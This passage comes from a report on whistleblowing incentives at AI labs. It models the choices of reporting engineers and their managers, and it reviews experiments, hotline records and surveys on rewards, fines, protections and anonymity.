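(chance of action × value of action) − (chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation) > −(chance of a penalty for silence × size of the penalty)

The left side is what she expects from reporting, and the right side is what she expects from silence. The value of action can include the safety of strangers, so she need not be selfish for the model to apply.

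Suppose she values a fix at 100 and sees a 30% chance that the company will make one. She also sees a 20% chance of retaliation, which would cost her 200. Reporting is worth 30 − 40 = −10. Silence costs her nothing, so she stays silent. Any one of three changes would lead her to report:

| Situation | Reporting is worth | Silence is worth | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30 − 40 = −10 | 0 | Silence |
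| Chance of action doubles to 0.6 | 60 − 40 = +20 | 0 | Report |
| Chance of retaliation halves to 0.1 | 30 − 20 = +10 | 0 | Report |
| The company fines silence 50, with probability 0.4 | 30 − 40 = −10 | −20 | Report |

The fine leaves her worse off than the other changes do. She reports only to avoid it, and she would be 10 better off if she had never noticed the danger, so she has a reason not to look closely at test results outside her own job. The model therefore predicts that a duty to report will bring in more reports from people who already know of a danger, but may reduce the number of people who find out about one.

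The duty also needs enforcement. If the chance of a fine falls below 0.2, she stays silent again. Companies can rarely prove that someone noticed a problem and said nothing, so even 0.2 may be optimistic.

Whether the engineer reports also depends on when managers retaliate. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models reporting in Britain's National Health Service and assumes that managers punish a reporter only when they reject her report. She then speaks up if the chance that they accept it exceeds (P + c) / (B + P), where B is the benefit of an accepted report, P the punishment after a rejected one and c her personal cost of reporting. With B at 100, P at 40 (a 20% chance of losing 200) and c at zero, the threshold is about 29%. The engineer's 30% is just above this, so she would report. On this assumption, a higher chance of acceptance makes her more likely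 to get the benefit and less likely to be punished. But a manager whose launch slips because of her report may resent her more than one who ignored it.

### The manager's choice

Suppose that a manager loses 50 units by acting on a warning, through staff time and a delayed release. The penalty for ignoring it is 200, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone will trace the decision to him. The expected penalty is 20, so he does nothing. To make him act by changing the penalty alone, the company would have to raise it above 500. If the company instead logs every report with the recipient's name, and the chance of tracing the decision rises to 50%, the expected penalty becomes 100, which is more than he loses by acting.

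Ercole reaches a similar result with a fuller model. Managers decline a report when the cost of investigating exceeds the sum of three things:

- the benefit of confirming a genuine report, multiplied by the probability that it is genuine;
- the future harm that an investigation would prevent;
- the liability they would face if their inaction came to light, multiplied by the probability of exposure and discounted for delay.

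Heavier liability therefore does little to make managers act when exposure is unlikely. Managers who expect to leave soon also have less to fear. If the manager in the example has a 50% chance of being gone and beyond the company's reach before anyone reads the log, his expected penalty falls from 100 to 50, and he no longer has a clear reason to act.

The log has the side effect of giving the manager a reason to keep reports out of it. Once a report is logged, his best option is to act, at a loss of 50. If he keeps it out, he can ignore it at an expected loss of 20, which leaves him 30 better off. He might ask the engineer to talk it over in person, or treat her message as part of an ordinary discussion. Since many people first raise concerns informally with their manager, he may only have to avoid writing anything down.

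A log therefore works best if the manager does not control it, for example if the engineer files her report directly and he receives a copy. The company can also punish concealment separately. An extra penalty of 400 for hiding a report, with the same 10% chance of discovery, would raise the expected cost of hiding and ignoring it to 60, more than the cost of acting. Alternatively, the company could reduce the manager's cost of acting by no longer counting safety delays against his performance. If this cut the cost from 50 to 15, he would act even without a log.

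Companies face the same temptation, because looking for wrongdoing may turn up something they can be punished for. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argue that high penalties alone may not induce a company to monitor its staff, investigate and report what it finds. They favour high penalties with a reduction for companies that do all three. Even a fully compliant company would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, so if the authorities detect one offence in four, it would pay $40 million for a $10 million harm. They thought the discount for compliance programmes in the US Sentencing Guidelines did not create the right incentives. Hamdani and Klement likewise show that harsh penalties on a professional firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

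### Why colleagues do not back the reporter

A manager who doubts a report may ask the rest of the team about it. In Ercole's model, colleagues who support the reporter have to give evidence, which exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. An engineer who confirms that a test was faulty may have to explain why she ran it too. If the manager then rejects the report, the engineer has also taken an unpopular side without changing the outcome. Colleagues who believe the reporter may therefore say nothing, and each person who stays silent makes speaking riskier for the others.

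Protecting the reporter's job can persuade her to speak, but managers may keep rejecting reports that nobody else supports. Ercole therefore recommends judging a policy by how many reports an investigation confirms, because the total can rise without anything improving. He also proposes an amnesty for colleagues who corroborate a report, adapted from the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess.

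Frequent changes of manager can make matters worse. Suppose 80% of reports are genuine in teams with a healthy reporting culture and 40% in teams with a poor one. A new manager thinks her team is equally likely to be either, and believes that half of all past reports were properly investigated. Her file labels each old report only "unsubstantiated", which covers both investigated false alarms and reports that nobody examined. A report has a 60% chance of getting this label in a healthy team and an 80% chance in a poor one, so each such entry multiplies her odds that the team's culture is healthy by 0.75.

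After five entries, the manager puts the chance of a healthy culture at about 19% and expects 48% of new reports to be genuine, down from 60%. But her predecessors may have ignored all five. Ercole's argument is theoretical, but the danger seems real for AI labs that reorganise often. A file that recorded what each manager did, and why, would prevent the mistake.

### How penalties for silence flood the recipient

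Penalties for silence can produce so many weak reports that the recipient cannot find the serious ones. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem in banking, where banks must report transactions that might be money laundering to the authorities. The authorities fine a bank for failing to report a case that they later prosecute, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

The same reasoning applies to an engineer who reviews 100 odd test results, of which 10 reveal a real danger. Her judgement is right 80% of the time. She will consider 26 results suspicious, made up of 8 dangerous and 18 harmless ones. The other 74 will look fine to her, although 2 are dangerous. Suppose that checking a result costs her 1, reporting it costs another 1, and somebody later discovers half of the dangers she missed. Her behaviour then depends on the fine for each missed danger:

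| Fine | What she does | Reports | Real dangers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 31.5 | Does not check the results | 0 | 0 |
| 31.5 to 74 | Checks them and reports the suspicious ones | 26 | 8 |
| Above 74 | Checks them and reports everything | 100 | 10 |

The upper limit on the fine comes from the results that look safe. Each has a 2 in 74 chance of being dangerous, and half of the missed dangers come to light, so she faces a 1 in 74 chance of a fine for each one she leaves out. Once the fine exceeds 74, reporting them all is cheaper.

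When she reports everything, two more dangers reach the safety team, but they are among 100 reports. If the team has time to investigate only 13 reports chosen at random, it will find 1.3 dangers on average, compared with four when she reports selectively. In Takáts's model, a bank that reports everything gives the authorities no more information than one that reports nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork.

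Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the harm becomes more serious, because the authorities search harder for serious crimes and so the same fine frightens banks more. In the engineer's case, if somebody discovered every missed danger instead of half, the upper limit would fall from 74 to 37. A lab that raised both its fines and its scrutiny after an accident could easily push its staff into reporting everything.

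The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found that American banks' reports of suspicious activity grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines also rose steeply, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The American agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing" by banks that wanted to avoid trouble. This fits the theory, although prosecutors may also have changed their priorities. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible if Italian banks had been reporting too little, since pressure does harm only above the upper limit.

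Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary exemption for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. A lab would be foolish to charge nervous employees a fee, but it could ask them to show how to reproduce a problem, and the effort required would act like a small fee. The authorities in the model learn only whether a bank filed a report, whereas an engineer can attach a transcript and say how confident she is, so the safety team can sort strong reports from weak ones. Fear of a fine may still lead her to exaggerate, and managers who face penalties for failing to escalate concerns may forward everything to the executives.

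### When a response reveals who reported

A company that acts on every report may reveal who made the reports. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a game between a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who can report the agent but cannot prove the claim. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

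Suppose a manager gains 5 per release by skipping a required test, and only one engineer knows. The safety office audits his team only if she reports him. He warns her that an audit will end her career at the company. Because an audit would prove she had talked, she stays silent and no audit takes place. He never has to carry out his threat, so he loses nothing by making it.

If the safety office also audits a quarter of all teams at random, he may be audited even when she has said nothing, and he cannot tell whether she prompted the audit. To keep his threat credible, he has to punish her after every audit. Suppose each punishment means a loss of 30 for him in lost work and legal risk. He then loses an average of 7.5 per release from random audits, more than he gains by skipping the test. The audits would also catch some skipped tests directly.

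Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal whose actions follow reports too closely will stop receiving them. This complicates the earlier finding that a better chance of action encourages people to speak. If the company doubles the chance of action to 0.6, but its response exposes the engineer and raises the chance of retaliation from 0.2 to 0.35, reporting is worth 60 − 70 = −10, the same as before. The company could hide her role by checking the same safeguard in every team or by waiting for a scheduled audit. It can't wait if a model is attacking somebody's servers, so she needs other protection in an emergency.

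Anonymous reporting is meant to prevent retaliation by hiding who made the report, but it may also make the report harder to follow up. Suppose anonymity cuts the chance of action from 0.3 to 0.15 and the chance of retaliation from 0.2 to 0.05. Reporting is then worth 15 − 10 = +5, and the engineer speaks up. But if only four people ran the test, her manager can probably guess who reported it. If the chance of retaliation falls only to 0.15, reporting anonymously is worth −15, which is worse than signing her name. In this model, anonymity therefore helps most in large groups and when the reporter can answer questions without revealing who she is.

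Waiting for several people to complain about the same manager can fail as a way to handle claims that nobody can verify. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows that if a tribunal adds up accusations to decide whether somebody committed at least one offence, and the punishment is severe, the reports can become almost uninformative. One reason is that an offender can make it unlikely that several witnesses have something to report at once. A witness who realises this will expect to be the only accuser, and may keep quiet even though her evidence is good.

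### Rewards

In the simple model, a reward leads to more reports by raising the value of reporting. When employees can choose where to report, the effect depends on who pays. Iwasaki (2025) models rewards that a regulator pays to people who report crimes outside the company. As the reward grows, internal reporting first becomes more likely, then less likely, and eventually stops. A moderate reward helps deter crime by making the threat of going outside more credible. If the reward is too large, employees skip internal reporting and report outside the company to collect it.

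Large rewards for whistleblowing can also limit what employees learn. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager finds a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. If the reward is too large, the manager keeps the defect to himself, and the worker can neither fix nor report it. This would be a serious problem at an AI lab, where colleagues routinely need each other's test results.

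Rewards may also attract false reports. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) weighs this risk against the personal losses that whistleblowers suffer. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) finds that the best policy depends on why people report. A bonus may do little to encourage an engineer who acts out of conscience, and her colleagues may trust her less if they think she reported for the money.

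### Small teams with unvested shares

The illustrative cost of retaliation, 200, is probably too low for many researchers at AI labs. A researcher who loses her job usually also loses her unvested equity, the shares she would have received by staying. If this raises the cost to 2,000, reporting is worth 30 − 400 = −370. Even if she were certain that the company would act, reporting would be worth −300, so a fine of 50 for silence would not change her decision. With a 30% chance of action, she would report only if the chance of retaliation were below 1.5%. In the model, protecting these researchers' shares would therefore do more to encourage reporting than small fines or better follow-up. A company could let shares continue to vest while a retaliation claim is pending.

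Some researchers report anyway because they value action far more highly. Someone who thinks a model could kill thousands of people might put the value at 10,000 and speak up despite the threat to her shares. This may help explain why the same lab has both outspoken critics and many silent employees. It also means that the most fearful people will file a large proportion of the reports, which makes it easier for managers to dismiss those who report as alarmists.

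Managers own shares too. If releasing without delay raises the value of a manager's shares by far more than 200, the penalty in the manager's model is too small to matter. Cancelling some of his unvested shares would be harder to ignore, but it would also give him more reason to hide reports, so the company would need a log that he could not control.

Law and contracts cannot easily protect a reporter from her colleagues. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, describes the personal harm of whistleblowing as mainly social ostracism and poorer job prospects. In a field with few frontier employers, a reputation for causing trouble can follow someone from one lab to the next. But a sought-after researcher may find work quickly and so can resign, an option the simple model leaves out.

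The model also treats the chance of retaliation as known, but employees mostly have to guess it from what happened to other people. If one well-publicised dismissal raises an engineer's estimate from 0.1 to 0.2, the value of reporting falls from +10 to −10, and she stays silent even if the company had good grounds for that dismissal.

A small team has one advantage over the large group Ercole assumes, in which each colleague decides alone whether to back the reporter. In a team of five, one colleague's support may be enough to convince the manager, and two engineers who trust each other can agree to report together.

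## Experiments on duties, protections and rewards

Colleagues who never discuss a problem may each assume that somebody else has reported it. Darley and Latané (1968) tested this effect with students in New York in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom until a recorded voice began to choke and stutter as if the speaker were having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person could hear and 31% of those who thought four could.

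In another experiment published that year, the same researchers let smoke drift through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two people working for the experimenters sat in the room and ignored it. The students had to decide whether the smoke meant danger, and their companions' calm suggested that it didn't. An engineer who shows an odd transcript to two senior colleagues and sees that neither is concerned is in much the same position.

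*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. People were less likely to help when bystanders were present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them sooner. This offers little reassurance about AI labs, where warnings are seldom so clear. According to the review in *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016), studies differ on whether having more witnesses affects workplace reporting.

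### What employees say they would do

In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. Participants imagined discovering fraud by their employer, and the researchers varied the law that applied: protection from retaliation, a duty to report, a fine for silence, or a small or large reward. They found that offering money sometimes reduced reporting.

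According to Schmolke and Utikal's summary of the results, the law made little difference to people who already felt strongly that they should report. People with weaker convictions were most willing to report when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. If the same is true at AI labs, new incentives would have less effect on a committed safety researcher than on a product engineer who notices a problem outside her own job.

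These answers are predictions, and participants thought they were more likely to report than other people were. Earlier research that Schmolke and Utikal cite found only a weak link between saying one would report and actually reporting.

### A command, a reward or a fine

Schmolke and Utikal therefore had 505 students make the decision with real money. In each group of five, everyone started with 100 points, worth €5. Player A could leave this equal split alone or switch to one that raised A and B to 120 points, cut C to 60, and left D and E at 100. B, C and D saw what A had done, but E did not. Each of the three witnesses could pay six points to inform E, who could then take away any number of A's points.

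The experimenters picked one witness at random and carried out only that person's choice, so nobody could leave the job to someone else. Some groups had no incentive to report. In others, the instructions said witnesses were "obliged" to inform E, with no penalty for disobeying. The remaining groups had a reward for reporting or a fine for silence, of either 10 or 50 points. The table gives the share of witnesses who chose to report the switch:

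| Condition | All witnesses | Gained from the switch (B) | Unaffected (D) | Lost from the switch (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Command | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The witnesses who gained are the most relevant to AI labs, where staff with shares can profit from an early release. A command alone had about the same effect on this group as the small reward. The comparison is rough, because each role's figure is based on only 15 to 18 people, and the command's effect on those who gained was only weakly significant. Students in a laboratory are also used to following instructions, and they never had to work with A afterwards. Still, OpenAI asks rather than requires its staff to raise AI safety concerns,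 and it could easily try firmer wording.

Fines worked best, but under unusually favourable conditions, because every silent witness the experimenters picked had to pay. Someone who cared only about money would spend six points to avoid a 10-point fine only if the chance of having to pay it were above 60%, or to avoid a 50-point fine only if that chance were above 12%. Schmolke and Utikal think rewards would work better in practice, because an authority that lacks information about misconduct will rarely discover who kept quiet about it.

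The rewards may also have led E to punish A less. E deducted an average of 66 points from A for switching when there was no incentive, but only 34 when witnesses could earn the small reward. Perhaps people take a paid report less seriously, although only 16 or 17 people in each condition decided how much to deduct.

The Journal of Business Economics has since published the study, according to the University of Mainz's *Whistleblowing* (2025).

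### Rewards and public opinion

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, made the setting more like a company. They assigned 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to be members of either three-person firms or the public. The firms first solved puzzles together, to build some loyalty. A manager could then "break the law" to double the firm's shared fund, half of which went to the two employees. Breaking the law cost each of six members of the public two tokens, worth a dollar. An employee could report the manager, which cost the employee five tokens and triggered an automatic fine of 14 tokens for the manager.

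Butler and colleagues varied three things. Some reporters received a 10-token reward. Some knew that the public could send them a smiling, neutral or frowning face. And in some sessions the public did not know that the manager's conduct cost them money. The share of employees willing to report was as follows:

| Condition | Public unaware of its losses | Public aware of its losses |
|---|---|---|
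| No reward, no messages | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no messages | 59% | 21% |
| Messages, no reward | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and messages | 40% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four comparisons. It had no apparent effect in the fourth, where five of 22 people reported in one group and five of 24 in the other. Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why. One possibility they suggest is that people who could see they were protecting the public already had a moral reason to report, and payment undermined it.

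On average, messages from the public lowered reporting by about 16 points when the losses were hidden and raised it by the same amount when the public could see the losses. Employees apparently expected an uninformed public to think of them as snitches, but they were mostly wrong. When losses were hidden and there was no reward, 72% of the public sent a smile and 11% sent a frown.

Weak monitoring at an AI lab resembles the hidden-loss condition because outsiders do not notice it until something goes wrong, so the result is a reason to keep the names of employees who report it out of the press, at least at first. But an engineer may worry more about her colleagues' opinion than the public's, and in this experiment neither the manager nor the other employee could send messages. In other experiments, participants cooperated less with a co-worker when they knew she had reported someone, and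 even less if she had been rewarded for it, so a lab that paid for reports would be wise to keep the payments secret.

### Protection brings more reports, but not always better ones

Protection from retaliation creates a risk that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work will file a weak complaint just to make himself harder to dismiss.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested the effects of protecting whistleblowers in a laboratory game based on a theoretical model. The model predicted that protection would increase reports, catch more misconduct and discourage people from misbehaving. In the experiment, protection increased reports but did not catch more misconduct or discourage it. Unfounded claims and less informative reports only partly explained this disappointing result.

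A company that protects its reporters should therefore expect to spend more on investigation. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safety team receives 20 reports a year, of which 10 are sound, and protection raises the total to 40, of which 14 are sound. If the team can still investigate only 20, chosen at random, it will examine an average of seven sound reports instead of 10. The company could then fix fewer dangers even though it heard about more. This is not a reason to leave reporters unprotected, since the experiment did not measure how retaliation affects them.

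### Rewards in real workplaces

Paying people to report their peers can fail outside the laboratory. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, ran a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education and found that moral concerns can reverse the effect of a financial reward, because some people find it unacceptable to take money for harming a colleague. This objection is probably weaker when the report concerns a model, because nobody may be to blame for the model's behaviour, but it would apply in full to a report that a teammate had skipped a test.

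The closest evidence from technology workers concerns suggestions, not warnings. *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas*, by Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth, studied a large technology company that invited staff to propose improvements to its products and processes. The company randomly assigned 19 teams to receive rewards for approved ideas or to carry on as before. Rewards substantially improved the quality of the ideas. More people took part, but each submitted fewer ideas, so the total stayed about the same. Participation remained broader after the rewards stopped.

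The company paid only for ideas that it approved, which gave staff a reason to submit their best ones. A lab could likewise reward only the concerns that an independent reviewer confirms, to limit the excess of weak reports that Takáts's model predicts when penalties for silence are high. Managers should not decide which warnings earn money, because a safety warning may delay their product, whereas an improvement usually pleases the people who approve it.

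High pay may make rewards for reporting less useful. Schmolke and Utikal describe a laboratory experiment by Stikeleather (2016) on theft from an employer. Rewards increased reporting, but so did higher wages, and an employer that already paid well gained less by adding a reward. Carpenter and colleagues, in an experiment that Butler and colleagues cite, found that sharing profits can encourage workers to report colleagues who shirk. Shirking costs shareholders money, but so does delaying a release, so owning shares might make an engineer less willing to report an unfinished safety test.

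Another concern is that rewards from regulators will draw reports away from companies. Iwasaki's model predicts this for very large rewards. However, *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated* (Leeb, 2025), published on an advocacy site, says a statistical study by Iwasaki found that reward laws do not discourage internal reporting. Both results could be right if existing rewards are too small to trigger the effect in the model.

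### What the recipient stands to gain

Schmolke and Utikal's second experiment, with 364 participants, varied whether the recipient of the report had lost from the misconduct, gained from it or been unaffected. Recipients who had gained took away an average of 8 points from the wrongdoer, compared with 62 for unaffected recipients and 73 for those who had lost.

Witnesses anticipated some of this. Among those harmed by the misconduct, 76% reported it when the recipient of the report had also lost, compared with 44% when the recipient was unaffected and 41% when the recipient had gained. Witnesses who were not harmed seldom reported to anyone. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date is like the recipient who gained, and staff can reasonably expect him to be less likely to act on a report than someone with no stake in the launch.

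A reporting system may even do harm if nothing happens to wrongdoers. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) draws this conclusion from a laboratory experiment on whether such systems deter misconduct when people expect little punishment. One plausible reason is that potential wrongdoers learn from each ignored report that they have nothing to fear.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether penalising supervisors for inaction makes them act on warnings or hide them. Existing experiments mostly test rewards, protections or punishments for the witness. The main ones also don't show how a manager's first response affects later reports, because Schmolke and Utikal's witnesses and Butler and colleagues' employees each decided only once, before learning how anyone would react. These gaps are large because an AI lab could quickly change how its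 managers respond to warnings.

A laboratory test of penalties for supervisors would be fairly easy to design. Some participants would play managers who earn more if a product ships on time. The experimenters would send them a mix of true and false warnings, and vary both the penalty for ignoring a true warning and whether managers could delete warnings. The results would show whether a higher penalty leads to more investigations or more deletions.

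Experiments on price-fixing may hint at how managers would respond to leniency for confessing. Schmolke and Utikal describe two in which members of a cartel could escape or reduce a fine by reporting the cartel. In both, leniency led to fewer cartels. But in the experiment where the same firms met repeatedly, the cartels that survived charged higher prices. Similarly, leniency might persuade some managers to admit that they ignored a warning, while those who still kept quiet might be hiding worse problems.

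### The tools side by side

| Tool | Change in the share who reported | Effect on false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Command without a penalty (Schmolke and Utikal) | +22 points | Could not occur |
| Reward of 10 or 50 points (Schmolke and Utikal) | +44 or +56 points | Could not occur |
| Fine of 10 or 50 points (Schmolke and Utikal) | +58 or +61 points | Could not occur |
| Reward, in four settings (Butler and colleagues) | −2 to +40 points | Could not occur |
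| Protection from retaliation (Mechtenberg and colleagues) | Increase | Unfounded claims occurred and reports became less informative |

In the two experiments with the clearest numbers, a witness could not make a false report. Schmolke and Utikal's recipient learned only what A had really done, and Butler and colleagues asked employees what they would do if the manager had broken the law. This makes the effects on willingness to report easy to measure, but it hides the main drawback of strong incentives, which is that they can also encourage mistaken reports. A fine that raises reporting from 33% to 94% looks excellent when every report is true, but it might look quite different if half the witnesses had seen only something odd and reported it to be safe.

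### From student games to an AI lab

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Reporting cost Schmolke and Utikal's students 30 cents. The small reward was about 1.7 times that cost, and the large one was more than eight times. Kokotajlo thought he was risking about $1.7 million in shares. For someone certain to lose that much, rewards in the same proportions would be about $2.8 million and $14 million, and protecting the shares would be far cheaper than paying either.

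The participants also didn't have to work out whether anything was wrong. They saw an unequal split of money or a manager breaking a stated law, while an engineer may have a transcript that three competent colleagues interpret in three different ways. Incentives can make her more willing to speak without making the transcript any clearer. The experiments therefore apply best to clear breaches, such as failing to run a test that the company's safety framework required. They apply much less to disputes over whether a new model design will be too hard to monitor, where the reporter mainly needs a competent person to judge the evidence.

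The direction of some results probably carries over to AI labs. People with something to gain from misconduct were reluctant to report it, and a recipient of reports who had gained from it did little about it. Neither finding depends on technical details, and both describe incentives that exist at AI labs. The size of the effects can't be assumed to carry over. A new sentence raised reporting by 22 points among students in Nuremberg, but that is not a reason to expect the same increase from a new sentence in a staff policy.

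No published experiment on reporting appears to have used staff at AI developers, but a lab could run one on itself. It could plant harmless faults in test results, such as a missing safeguard check, and randomly vary the reporting rules between teams. Because the lab would know where the faults were, it could count false alarms and the faults that staff missed or didn't report, and see which managers passed warnings on. Staff would need to know in advance that such exercises happen and that nobody will be disciplined over them. Otherwise, they might learn to distrust the reporting channel.

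## Reporting records and surveys

Company hotline records show how employees behave when their own jobs are at stake, unlike experiments on students. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and fines. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for managing reports.

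### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch used three measures of how actively a company used its reporting system, including the number of reports. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier version of the study, covers just over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five in six companies do. Over the next three years, the company with heavier use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

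Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports faced fewer lawsuits, and they infer that managers use the reports to fix problems before anyone sues. The most obvious source of error would push the result the other way, because a company with a lot of wrongdoing should receive more reports and also face more lawsuits.

But good management could explain both. The heavy users were also more profitable and, in a subsample of large companies, better governed. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Capable executives may encourage staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for reasons unrelated to the hotline. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly choose which offices promote the hotline and compare outcomes with those at other offices. Lawsuits are also a poor proxy for safety at an AI lab, because the lab could ignore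 a dangerous model for years before the model harmed anyone with grounds to sue.

Executives sometimes worry that a busy hotline will encourage staff to complain to regulators as well. Stubben and Welch found no evidence of this.

*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) reports that second-hand reports were more likely than first-hand ones to help a company avoid lawsuits and fines. First-hand reports often concerned small personal grievances, such as a broken thermostat, while second-hand reports more often accused a colleague of serious misconduct. Reports with few details were also unusually useful, because some people write two vague lines to find out whether anyone trustworthy will call them back. A lab that required a reproducible transcript with every report would receive fewer weak reports, but it might also lose these short, useful ones.

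### Why better-led teams recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors. She discovered by accident how much a count of errors can depend on people's willingness to report them.

Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. The rate they detected ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson surveyed staff about their unit, then ranked the units by detected errors and by the nurse manager's coaching. Units that ranked higher for coaching tended to have higher rates of detected errors. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

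Edmondson thought that staff in those units were more willing to report errors, and two of her findings support this. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the order of the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

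With only eight units, one unusual unit could change the result considerably. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected, so the study does not show that open teams are safer. Its results do suggest that ranking teams by their number of reports could be badly misleading. An executive who compared two AI teams that way might reward the one whose engineers were afraid of their manager.

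### What the hotline benchmarks count

The largest collection of recent figures is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX calculates each figure for every organisation and then takes the median:

| Measure | Median organisation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
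| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% |
| Share substantiated, all reports | 44% |
| Share substantiated, named reports | 50% |
| Share substantiated, anonymous reports | 34% |
| Time to close a case | 28 days |

At the median rate, a lab with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year. Far fewer or far more would not be unusual, since the middle 80% of organisations ranged from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees. Much of the variation depends on what an organisation counts. The median was 1.06 for organisations that logged only web and telephone reports and 2.36 for those that also logged emails and conversations.

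NAVEX leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company with 500 employees needs at least two reports per 100 employees to be included, which is above the median. NAVEX also sells systems for logging all reports in one place, which gives it a commercial reason to recommend them and to treat a rising number of reports as good news. Its interpretations therefore call for more caution than its counts, which no other source matches in size. A rival provider, Safecall (2026), reports a similar share of anonymous cases, at 56%.

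More than half of reports are anonymous at the median organisation, but Welch and Stubben found that only 28.5% of the people who reported did so anonymously. These figures can both be true because large organisations receive most of the reports and tend to have a smaller anonymous share. Weighting NAVEX's 2025 figures for each type of report by how common that type is gives a similar overall share, with about 28% of all reports anonymous.

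"Substantiated" means that an investigation found a report at least partly correct. NAVEX excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information, so the share of all reports that investigators confirm is lower than 44%. Anonymous reports are substantiated less often partly because investigators can't easily ask the reporter questions. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Anonymous reporters may also report different kinds of problems, so anonymity may not explain the whole gap between 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones.

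These hotlines mostly receive reports unlike a concern about a dangerous AI model. Almost half of all reports concerned workplace conduct, such as harassment or rudeness, while product quality and safety accounted for 0.69%. Investigators substantiated 69% of those product reports, perhaps because they can test a product, whereas conduct complaints often require them to choose between two accounts of a conversation. The closest AI equivalent would be a report of a failed safeguard that others can reproduce. Reports that a release is reckless would probably be substantiated much less often, and the term "substantiated" may not apply to such a judgment.

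Staff may make little use of a reporting channel even where the law requires companies to have one. European law requires one at most medium-sized and large companies. Yet organisations based in Europe had a median of 0.67 reports per 100 employees in 2024, less than half the North American figure, according to NAVEX (2025). The European rate was up from 0.49 a year earlier, so staff may still be getting used to the channels. They may also have other people to go to, such as a works council.

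### What employees say in surveys

Hotline records leave out everyone who stayed silent, so estimates of silence have to come from surveys. Surveys disagree widely about how common it is:

| Survey | What it asked about | Share of witnesses who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2024, 21,543 US employees | First-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour by colleagues or a manager in the past year | 43% |
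| Ethisphere, 2020–2024, client surveys | Misconduct the employee witnessed | 50% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024, 12,000 employees in 16 countries | Awareness of conduct in the past year that broke the law or the organisation's ethical standards | 64% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023, global | Misconduct the employee observed | 72% |

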